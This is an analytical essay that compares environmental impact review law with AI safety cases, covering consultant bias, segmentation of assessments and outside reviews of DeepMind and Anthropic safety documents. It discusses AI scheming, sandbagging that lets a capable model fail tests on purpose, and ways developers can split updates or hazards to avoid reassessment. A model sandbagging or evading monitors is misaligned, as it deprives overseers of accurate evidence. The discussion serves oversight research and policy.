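The Canadian news outlet The Narwhal covered a proposed gas terminal in British Columbia. The company behind the project hired an engineering firm, which reported that salmon did not use a nearby eelgrass bed as a nursery. A 1973 report had rated the same place as highly significant for young salmon. The contradiction is suspicious, but the habitat could have changed in the four decades between the reports, and one controversial project cannot show how often paid consultants get such findings wrong.

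Pollution audits in India provide much better evidence. Factories in the state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The researchers assigned auditors to about half of the factories, chosen at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors more for accurate readings.

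Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

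Medical research shows a smaller effect that is harder to detect. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by funder. Company-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to report favourable results and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks of the studies' methods did not explain the difference, which may come from earlier choices, such as which rival treatment to test a drug against.

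Environmental forecasts and AI safety cases leave more room for such choices than a smokestack reading does, and nobody can check a forecast when it is made. The payer therefore probably has some influence on them, though these studies cannot show how much.

### What "independently evaluate" should mean

Section 107(f) protects against a biased author mainly by requiring the agency to "independently evaluate" the document, but it does not define that phrase. Farber asked whether an agency could just certify that it had done so, or whether it might have to consult other agencies, invite public comment or write a separate document about the disputed issues. He compared the agency to a trial judge who asks both sides for draft findings and signs the winner's draft. Appeals courts tend to dislike that practice, and he expected judges to be similarly sceptical of a statement that an agency had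 adopted from an applicant. An agency that signs the applicant's draft unread now risks less than he supposed, because the Supreme Court has since told judges to defer more to agencies, and the permitting law of December 2026 limited judges to sending a faulty review back.

Farber's question suggests some practical tests. The table applies them to the mine and to the five-line AI safety case.

| Test | The Bureau evaluates the mine's statement | An outside evaluator examines the AI safety case |
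|---|---|---|
| Rerun a key analysis | It runs the groundwater model again with dry-season figures. | It repeats the biological tests with its own questions and more time. |
| Consult other experts | It asks government hydrologists who have never worked for the company. | It asks virologists with no ties to the developer whether the danger line is in the right place. |
| Publish a separate evaluation | It lists what it checked, what it changed and what it still doubts. | It states which claims it confirmed, which it disputes and which it could not examine. |

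Redoing one or two analyses, rather than the whole assessment, may be enough if the conclusion depends on them and the evaluator picks them after the author has finished. The author then cannot prepare only those parts well. But a rerun can check only line 5 of the AI safety case, so other experts still need to check lines 3 and 4.

An agency that quietly corrects an applicant's draft leaves no record of what was wrong with it. A separate, published evaluation would provide that record and let outsiders look for patterns across applicants. If an agency evaluated fifty applicants' drafts and published no substantial disagreement with any of them, its evaluations would probably be worthless.

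An AI evaluator that the developer chooses and pays could pass all of these tests and still be less independent than Cardno Entrix formally was. Cardno Entrix took its instructions from a government department, whereas a private evaluator may answer only to its client, like the applicant's consultant in the Interior Department's rule. Even the Illinois law on audits lets the developer select its auditor and choose a different one the next year.

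Disclosure would help readers judge the evaluator's independence if it included figures. The evaluator could state what share of its income came from the developer, what other work it hoped to get from the company, and how many of its staff had worked there. Officials at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told the inspectors that they informally treat private work for the applicant as harmless if it brings in less than 1 percent of a consultancy's annual revenue. An AI evaluator with annual revenue of $10 million would reach that limit at $100,000 from one developer. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that relied on their fees could hardly stay below the limit. It would need grants, public money or payment from a common fund.

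A government could also use third-party contracting for AI, with the developer paying and an agency giving the instructions. After Keystone XL, the agency would be wise to invite the bidders itself. It would also need staff who understood model testing well enough to direct the winner and notice poor work. In the pipeline review, ERM could communicate with TransCanada only when State Department officials allowed it, except to send its bills. That rule would be hard to apply to AI, because an evaluator may need daily help from the developer's engineers to run the model at all. The agency could ask for a log of those contacts instead. As in Gujarat, it could also pay a second team to repeat a random sample of the tests, so that an evaluator who softened a result for a client would risk being caught.

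## How a large risk can be split into small assessments

Even an evaluator with no ties to the developer can approve a dangerous project if the developer submits it in pieces. A mining company could apply for an access road this year, a pit next year and a waste heap the year after. A short assessment of each might correctly find no significant effect, but nobody would have assessed the mine as a whole. Lawyers call this segmentation, and American courts developed several tests for detecting it in environmental reviews. An AI developer could similarly split a model's risks by improving the model in small steps or by judging each hazard separately.

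### A highway up to the edge of a park

In the 1960s Texas planned an expressway from San Antonio's airport to the city centre, with the federal government paying half the construction cost. In December 1969 the Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, said he could not justify the middle section, which ran through a large park. He offered to authorise the two end sections if Texas would study other routes for the middle. Texas agreed in August 1970, and Volpe authorised the end sections nine days later, although nobody had written an environmental impact statement for them.

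Volpe regarded this as a compromise between the road's supporters and the park's defenders. But the end sections ran up to the park from the north and south, so once they were built, the obvious way to join them was through the park. The Texas Observer (1971) reported that dissenting Supreme Court justices had likened the end sections to "gun barrels" pointing at the parks.

In *Named Individual Members of the San Antonio Conservation Society* (1971), the Fifth Circuit halted work on a road through a park. It relied mainly on section 4(f) of a 1966 transport act, which forbids federal approval of such a road if there is a feasible and prudent alternative. The judges held that the Secretary of Transportation could not approve such a project in parts, because building the end sections first would make the loss of parkland inevitable or leave very few alternatives. The federal government had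 argued that the National Environmental Policy Act did not apply to the end sections, but the court rejected this argument because it depended on the same division of the project.

The Fifth Circuit added that the objectors did not have to prove bad faith. An AI regulator would need the same rule, since a developer may release a model in small steps for ordinary commercial reasons and still avoid a full assessment.

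Texas told the court that it would build the road with its own money if necessary. The judges ruled that Texas could not avoid federal law that way, but Congress later allowed it to. According to the Texas Transportation Museum's *Automobiles and Roads in San Antonio*, legislation in 1973 ended federal involvement in the project, and the road opened in February 1978.

### Parts that depend on one another

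In 1981 the US Forest Service approved a gravel road in the Jersey Jack area of a national forest in Idaho. It assessed the road but not the logging the road was meant to serve, and found no significant impact. It then assessed the timber sales one at a time, without considering their combined effect or the effect of the road. A trial judge accepted this, reasoning that a joint study would require "needless speculation".

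The Ninth Circuit appeals court disagreed. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), it ordered a single impact statement for the road and the timber sales. According to a summary of the case by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, the court's main reason was that loggers could not reach the timber without the road, and the Service would not have built the road without the timber. Since logging was the reason for the road, the Service could hardly call the logging speculative. An official had also written that sales in the near future depended on finishing parts of the road early.

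The Environmental Law Reporter (1988) summarises a later case that had the same result. It concerned the reconstruction of another logging road, and the Service had awarded the construction contracts before it wrote the assessments.

The most detailed ruling concerns a gas pipeline from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. Between 2010 and 2013 the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company laid a larger pipe beside the eastern part of its old one, in four projects. The first covered about 130 miles but left seven gaps. The second filled one gap, the third filled five and the fourth filled the last. Opponents calculated that the four projects together permanently cleared 628 acres of forest.

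In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the Commission had unlawfully segmented its review of four connected projects by assessing each one alone. The Commission found that the third project would have no significant impact, although during that review the first was already under construction and the Commission was also considering the other two.

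The Commission had relied on four tests from a 1987 case about a subway. An agency could assess one part of a larger scheme by itself if the part:

- had logical end points;
- had substantial independent utility, meaning that it would be useful without the other parts;
- left open the choice of alternatives;
- did not irretrievably commit federal money to related projects.

The dispute over the pipeline concerned the first two. The Commission argued that no end point on the line was more logical than any other. The judges replied that the company could have applied for approval one foot at a time by that reasoning.

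The Commission argued that the third project had independent utility because customers had signed contracts for the capacity it would add. But their gas would flow through all the new sections, and nobody took delivery from the third project alone. The first project had added 350,000 dekatherms of capacity a day with 130 miles of pipe (a dekatherm is about 1,000 cubic feet of gas), while the third added 636,000 with only 40 miles. The company itself had explained that the expensive first project made the third one cheap.

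Independent utility is harder to judge in a network. In an earlier case about widening a Maryland highway, the same court observed that every stretch of road makes other stretches more useful. If that were enough to require assessing them together, no agency could assess a road separately. The pipeline was easier to judge because it was a single line without branches.

### Proposals that are pending together

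The four pipeline projects were also close in time, which matters under *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the leading Supreme Court case on related proposals. Environmental groups wanted one impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains, which covers parts of Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas. The Interior Department had written a statement for its national coal-leasing programme and others for particular mines, but none for the region.

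The U.S. Supreme Court refused to order a regional statement. NEPA requires a statement when an agency has a proposal, and nobody had proposed a plan for the region. The justices reasoned that without a plan, the Department could not predict how much coal mining would occur, so it would have nothing definite to assess.

The justices did agree with the groups that when several proposals with a cumulative effect on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider their effects together. The agency decides which proposals belong together, and a court may overturn that choice only if it is arbitrary. The agency may also approve one mine before it finishes the joint study if the mine has its own adequate statement and the approval does not commit the agency to the others. The joint study must then include that mine's effects.

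Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, objected that this left courts powerless until an agency made a formal proposal. He would have let courts intervene earlier in a few cases, because officials who study a decision after making it tend to look for reasons to justify it.

Another weakness of the rule about pending proposals is that applicants choose when to apply. The D.C. Circuit said that if the first pipeline project had entered service ten years earlier, the timing would have supported a separate review of the third. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the Commission later cited timing when it refused to review four projects by another pipeline company, Transco, together. The Commission had approved one of them almost a year before Transco proposed the project under review, and two others were not yet fully defined. It also found that the project under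 review did not rely on the others.

A pipeline company that spaces out its applications loses revenue while it waits, but an AI developer loses much less because it normally finishes one update before releasing the next. The table lists the courts' tests, reworded as questions about AI.

| Test | Where it mattered | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Does one part limit the choices for the rest? | The San Antonio highway | Will customers come to depend on this version so heavily that withdrawing it becomes impractical? |
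| Would the developer build each part without the others? | The Idaho logging road | Would the company have trained its internal model if it had not needed it to build the public one? |
| Does each part begin and end at a sensible point? | The gas pipeline | Is there a technical reason for releasing the improvement as five updates? |
| Are the parts under consideration at the same time? | The coal region and the gas pipeline | Is the next version already in training? |

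### What survives the changes of 2025

The logging and pipeline rulings relied on a passage in the 1978 rules that required agencies to assess "connected actions" together. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew those rules in 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal the following January in its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Courts had already begun to question whether the Council could issue binding rules at all, according to the Congressional Research Service.

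In its new guidance, however, the Council tells agencies to consider only the "proposed action at hand", as quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026). Under the guidance, which follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Seven County*, agencies need not analyse other projects that are separate in time or place. The guidance is not binding, but several agencies have changed their own procedures too. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Interior Department no longer requires an analysis of cumulative effects.

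*Kleppe* should survive the withdrawal, because the Supreme Court based it on the statute and decided it two years before the rules existed. The highway ruling rests mainly on a different statute. The D.C. Circuit also found that the Commission failed under the older subway tests, so objectors to a similar pipeline could still cite those tests. They would have a reasonable argument if one agency had several physically dependent projects before it at once, but would probably lose if the company had spaced its applications a few years apart.

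Even a successful challenge may come too late. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, in a separate opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, pointed out that several of the pipeline projects were complete by the time the court ruled. The only practical result could be a more thorough study. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, makes that the normal result by letting construction continue while the agency corrects its review.

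### Why dividing is sometimes right

Dividing a large project can also make an assessment more accurate, because nobody knows much about the later stages when the project begins. In the subway case, the city had dropped its plans for a large system and wanted to build a shorter line. A rule requiring a study of the whole system would have made the agency assess tunnels the city no longer planned to build.

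A study of everything might also never end. The government told the Supreme Court that the coal region covered 90,000 square miles and had only 30 active or proposed mines, few of them within 50 miles of another. A regional study would have required guessing where companies would dig next, and each new application could have made the study out of date. Meanwhile, no mine could have opened, even one that would have done little harm.

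The same is true of AI. A developer cannot say what its models will be able to do in three years, and a safety case covering those future abilities would be mostly guesses. If every small correction required a full assessment, developers would postpone corrections, including those that make a model safer.

This is a good defence of splitting an assessment as long as later decisions remain open. The short subway line did not oblige anyone to build the rest, but the San Antonio end sections left little choice about the middle, so officials had in effect chosen the park route before they finished studying it.

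Agencies can reduce the problem by writing a broad statement first and narrower ones later, a practice known as tiering. The broad statement covers choices that cannot be made site by site, such as which technology to develop. The narrower statements rely on it and add details about each site. A 1973 case concerned the Atomic Energy Commission's development of breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA* explains that separate statements for each test facility were not enough. The D.C. Circuit required another for the whole programme, to be written while the government could still reconsider it.

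Tiering fails if each document leaves the difficult questions to another, as happened with the Idaho road. In 1974 the Forest Service wrote a statement for the entire forest, in which it promised a detailed plan and a separate statement for each area before anyone developed roadless land. According to the Ninth Circuit, the Service completed ten of these plans, but none for Jersey Jack. It then switched to a single new plan for the whole forest, which it had not finished when the road case reached the appeals court.

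An AI developer's safety framework resembles a broad environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and its reports on particular models resemble the narrower statements. If the framework says that the company will assess the risk of theft separately for each model, a reviewer should check that those assessments appear in the reports. The framework also has to stay current. The 2023 amendments to NEPA let agencies rely on a broad study for five years unless important new information appears, but five years would be far too long for AI.

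### When developers have to assess a model again

Developers keep changing their models after release by training them further, connecting them to new tools and letting them work longer on each task. Laws and company policies therefore have to define which changes require a new assessment.

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires the developer to explain in its own framework how it decides. A developer may therefore be able to avoid a new report by splitting an improvement into smaller updates. It can't stay below the law's computing power threshold by splitting training into stages, because the law adds the computing power used for later training to the amount used originally.

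SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries also applies to each incident separately. If a model contributed to ten separate attacks that each killed 40 people, the total would be 400 deaths, but none of the attacks would reach the casualty threshold.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's duty to manage risk continues through every update, whether or not the update counts as a new model. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. Four companies could therefore modify the model one after another, each using a quarter of the original computing power, and together double the computing power spent on it without any of them exceeding the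 threshold.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They may assess a model less thoroughly if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have had a full assessment. Without that condition, a developer could compare each new model with a slightly weaker one and eventually release a model much more capable than the last one that anyone had studied properly.

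Company frameworks have used several kinds of triggers for testing, often stated in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains in how efficiently developers use it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

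Anthropic's October 2024 policy addressed the accumulation of small changes more directly. It required a new comprehensive assessment if a model had four times the effective compute of the last model assessed this way. It also required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, even if no single step was large. Companies often change these policies, and may loosen these triggers in later versions.

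An assessment can also be split between internal and public use, because SB 53 has developers cover internal use in confidential summaries and released models in public reports. Suppose a company trains a powerful internal model to write the training data for its public one. A hidden fault in the internal model may pass to the public model. The internal summary might cover only what the internal model could do inside the company, and the public report only what customers could do with the public model. The Idaho ruling suggests that if the company built the internal model in order to make the public one, it should assess them together.

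### Five small updates

Suppose a developer's framework requires a new assessment when a model's score on a test of dangerous capability rises by 50 percent. The developer's last fully assessed model scored 100, and the developer then releases five updates, each raising the score by 15 percent.

| Version | Score | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the last full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
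| Assessed model | 100 | | |
| Update 1 | 115 | 15% | 15% |
| Update 2 | 132 | 15% | 32% |
| Update 3 | 152 | 15% | 52% |
| Update 4 | 175 | 15% | 75% |
| Update 5 | 201 | 15% | 101% |

For example, a framework might require a new assessment when a model's score rises by 50 percent, and a developer might release five updates that each raise the score by 15 percent. If the framework compares each update with the previous version, the developer never has to reassess the model, even though its score doubles (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). If the framework compares each update with the last assessed model, the third update triggers a new assessment (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). Both rules use the same 50 percent figure, so an outsider who read only that number could not tell a strict framework from one that might never require a reassessment.

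A model whose score doubles is not necessarily twice as dangerous. It might be no more dangerous at 140 than at 100, but at 150 be able to guide a novice through the hardest step of making a weapon. That uncertainty is a reason to review the third update, since the original assessment contains no evidence about a model that scores that high.

### Ten small hazards

A developer can also divide a risk by listing its causes separately. Suppose its framework accepts any hazard with less than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The developer identifies ten hazards, each with a chance of 0.5 percent, and all ten pass. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

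1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9 percent. That is nearly five times the limit.

The combined chance changes if the hazards are related. It could be as low as 0.5 percent if the same event, such as the theft of the model, would set off all ten, and it would be 5 percent if no two could happen in the same year. The developer therefore has to explain how the hazards are related before anyone can combine their chances.

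The result also depends on how finely the developer divides its list of hazards. A 1.5 percent chance of a biological attack would fail the test. If the developer listed attacks with bacteria, viruses and toxins separately, at 0.5 percent each, all three would pass. When the limit applies to each hazard, a developer can therefore pass by making its list longer, without changing the model.

### A cumulative test and its cost

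A regulator could close most of these gaps with four rules:

1. The developer measures every change from the last fully assessed version, and counts new tools and wider access as well as further training.
2. It carries out a full assessment at least every six months if the model has changed at all.
3. It applies the risk limit to the total from all hazards, including those from internal use and from older versions still in service.
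4. It assesses two systems together if it would not have built one without the other.

The first rule needs scores that are comparable over time. When a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, the developer has to switch to a harder test. The developer should then run the new test on the last assessed version too, so it has to keep that version available.

The cost depends on how fast the model improves. Suppose the developer releases an update every month, each raising the score by 15 percent, and a full assessment costs $2 million and takes six weeks. If improvement is measured from the last assessed version, every third update requires an assessment, so the four assessments each year cost $8 million and take 24 weeks. Assessing every update would cost $24 million and take 72 weeks, more than one team could do in a year. If each update were compared only with the previous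 one, none would require an assessment, and the cumulative increase would be missed.

A limit on the total risk requires more evidence. To keep ten hazards below 1 percent together, the developer has to keep each one to about 0.1 percent on average. If it could measure a hazard by repeated trials, it would need about 600 trials without a failure to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the chance was below 0.5 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it was below 0.1 percent. Across ten hazards, the number of trials would rise from about 6,000 to 30,000. No such trials exist for the most serious hazards, so the developer would have to rely on expert judgement about even smaller probabilities, which are harder to estimate and easier to distort.

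The rules could also delay useful repairs. An update that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests more often might also raise its general abilities enough to require a full assessment, and users would keep the less safe version during that assessment. The regulator could let the developer release such a repair immediately and assess it afterwards. Developers would then be tempted to describe ordinary improvements as repairs, so the regulator would have to check some of these claims by comparing test results from before and after the change.

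## What outside reviewers have found in AI safety documents

A regulator may learn little from comparing test results before and after an update if the argument built on those results is unsound. Outsiders have examined only a few of these arguments closely. Safety engineers, working almost entirely from published documents, reviewed a safety case by Google DeepMind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to confidential material. The two groups found different kinds of fault, largely because METR could see much more.

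### DeepMind's scheming inability safety case

A model schemes if it secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm in this way. Like the five-line safety case, this is an inability argument, so DeepMind did not have to prove that the model's goals were good. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is operating.
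2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on DeepMind's tests.

With H for severe harm through scheming, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is

H → (S and A); not (S and A); therefore not H.

The final step is valid, so a critic has to show that a premise is false, poorly supported or too vague to test.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review by six people, some of whom had never worked on a safety case before. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the safety case's top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

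Each reviewer first read the document alone and noted concerns, so that nobody's opinion would influence the others'. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument, tested every step and then criticised the other's work. They recorded their doubts as "defeaters" and attached each one to the step it challenged. A developer can answer such a list item by item, and a reader can see which steps are still in doubt. The team also wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model. The reviewers tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy because people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence of safety.

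### A claim without clear limits

DeepMind's document did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere the company described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and wrote that society should decide which harms qualify. Barrett and colleagues replied that until society does so, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its argument covers. For their review they used losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without a figure like this, nobody can refute the claim, because DeepMind can always answer that a particular disaster was not severe enough.

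The scope was unclear in other ways. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards that would surround it in use. They did not know whether the claim covered honest mistakes, or a person misusing a model that was also scheming. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research.

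The case also did not make clear when it would stop being valid. Its argument depends on the models lacking certain abilities, but DeepMind is working to add some of them because they make a product more useful. The reviewers wanted the document to state what behaviour would invalidate the case.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind based its view that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth on experience with human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The document described its support for this premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the analogy, with no formal modelling or worked examples.

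The reviewers then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into service that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases a single change got past the normal controls without anyone having to hide anything. A model with permission to make similar changes might therefore do severe harm with very little stealth.

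DeepMind could object that both failures were accidents. A saboteur would have to find a harmful change that passes the checks, whereas companies make so many changes that one occasionally goes wrong by chance. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half the $1 billion in the reviewers' definition of severe harm, so only CrowdStrike counts as a counterexample under that definition. But one counterexample is enough to refute a premise that such harm cannot happen. DeepMind could repair the argument by showing that no model has permission to make a change that reaches millions of computers at once, which would require evidence about the company's controls as well as the model.

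### What the tests could support

DeepMind supported its premise about situational awareness with two papers that it cited as expert consensus. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the papers showed at most that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that "basic" awareness was the right minimum for severe harm.

To judge the test results, the reviewers asked whether the evidence E would be more likely if the claim C were true than if it were false. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio,

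P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

The reviewers gave no numbers, because any estimate would be subjective and the tests overlapped, but invented figures show why the measure is useful. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails a test 95 percent of the time, and a model with the ability fails 10 percent of the time. A failure then makes the odds that the ability is absent 9.5 times higher. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a capable model deliberately fails a test. If a capable model did this half the time, it would fail 55 percent of the time overall, and a failure would make the odds only about 1.7 times higher.

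The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities being tested in real use. DeepMind had itself listed several reasons its argument might fail, but it had not estimated the risk that remained because of them or explained why that risk was acceptable.

These findings don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the document only as research. They praised the document as unusually explicit and blamed its gaps on the immaturity of the field. They said that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending weeks reconstructing it. A regulator with the power to refuse a case could also reject it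 early and request the missing information.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Unlike Barrett and colleagues, METR has had contact with a developer. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents during the process. METR admitted that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

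METR's most critical review concerned a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse and that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

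METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. If it had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Reviewers therefore have a strong reason to judge an argument separately from its conclusion, since a developer that gets the right answer from a poor survey may use the same method on a more dangerous model. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as received and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections. It recommended the first to readers, which kept the report's faults on the record.

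The public version of Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was more confident than the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

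The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence was a defensible description of the central estimate, but an official who read only the public version could not have noticed that it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

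### The November assessment of AI research

METR published the review alongside a much larger study of its own, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it made its own estimate instead of checking one by Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. That is about six person-months, not vastly more than the DeepMind review took, so access probably made more difference than effort.

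METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

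METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but was substantially uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making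 models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

A reader can therefore check the arithmetic of the benchmark estimate but not the evidence METR trusted most. News reports can omit even the qualifications that METR did publish. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than one about well-specified tasks.

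METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, so the public has to trust METR to object even when doing so might prevent its next review.

### What a redacted version can still show

As Anthropic points out, some secrecy is reasonable because the evidence could help attackers as well as rivals. The company said it made the November redactions to avoid accelerating other AI developers. If research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing a method that speeds it up further would add to the danger. But redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

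Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evidence about risk should be public. The study of how humans might lose control of AI is young, and companies seldom make standard claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. If experts judge the evidence in private, other researchers cannot learn which methods work, and the field will struggle to agree on standards. A financial auditor's opinion is useful to people who cannot see the underlying accounts partly because auditors already share such standards.

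Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was willing to accept the redactions in exchange for getting the assessment at all, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. METR also found the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 report justified on balance. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again read an unredacted version and discussed the redactions for the public one.

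Judging redactions is not enough, because a document can also leave evidence out entirely and so look more open than it is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

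Developers could often publish a general description of sensitive material instead of removing it entirely. For the August report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the resulting review, which Anthropic published. The review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for entirely removing one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment when the company could have described it abstractly. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, as the review acknowledged, but the suggestion is sensible.

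The table applies it to the five-line safety case.

| Confidential material | What the public version could still state | What only a reader of the full version can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions about biological weapons | How many there were, who wrote them, the score and the danger line | Whether they cover the hardest steps in making a weapon |
| The design of the monitoring software | What share of staged attacks it caught | Whether an attacker who knew the design could avoid it |
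| Training methods | How much the developer expects the model to improve in a year | Whether the forecast fits the internal data |
| An incident with an earlier model | What kind of failure occurred and how serious it was | Whether the summary leaves out the worst part |

The last column needs a reader whom the developer does not control. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which set its terms. Those terms can be stricter than the ones METR had in November. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. The review was published without redactions or changed conclusions,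 but readers would never have heard of it if Anthropic had vetoed it.

### Secret impact statements under NEPA

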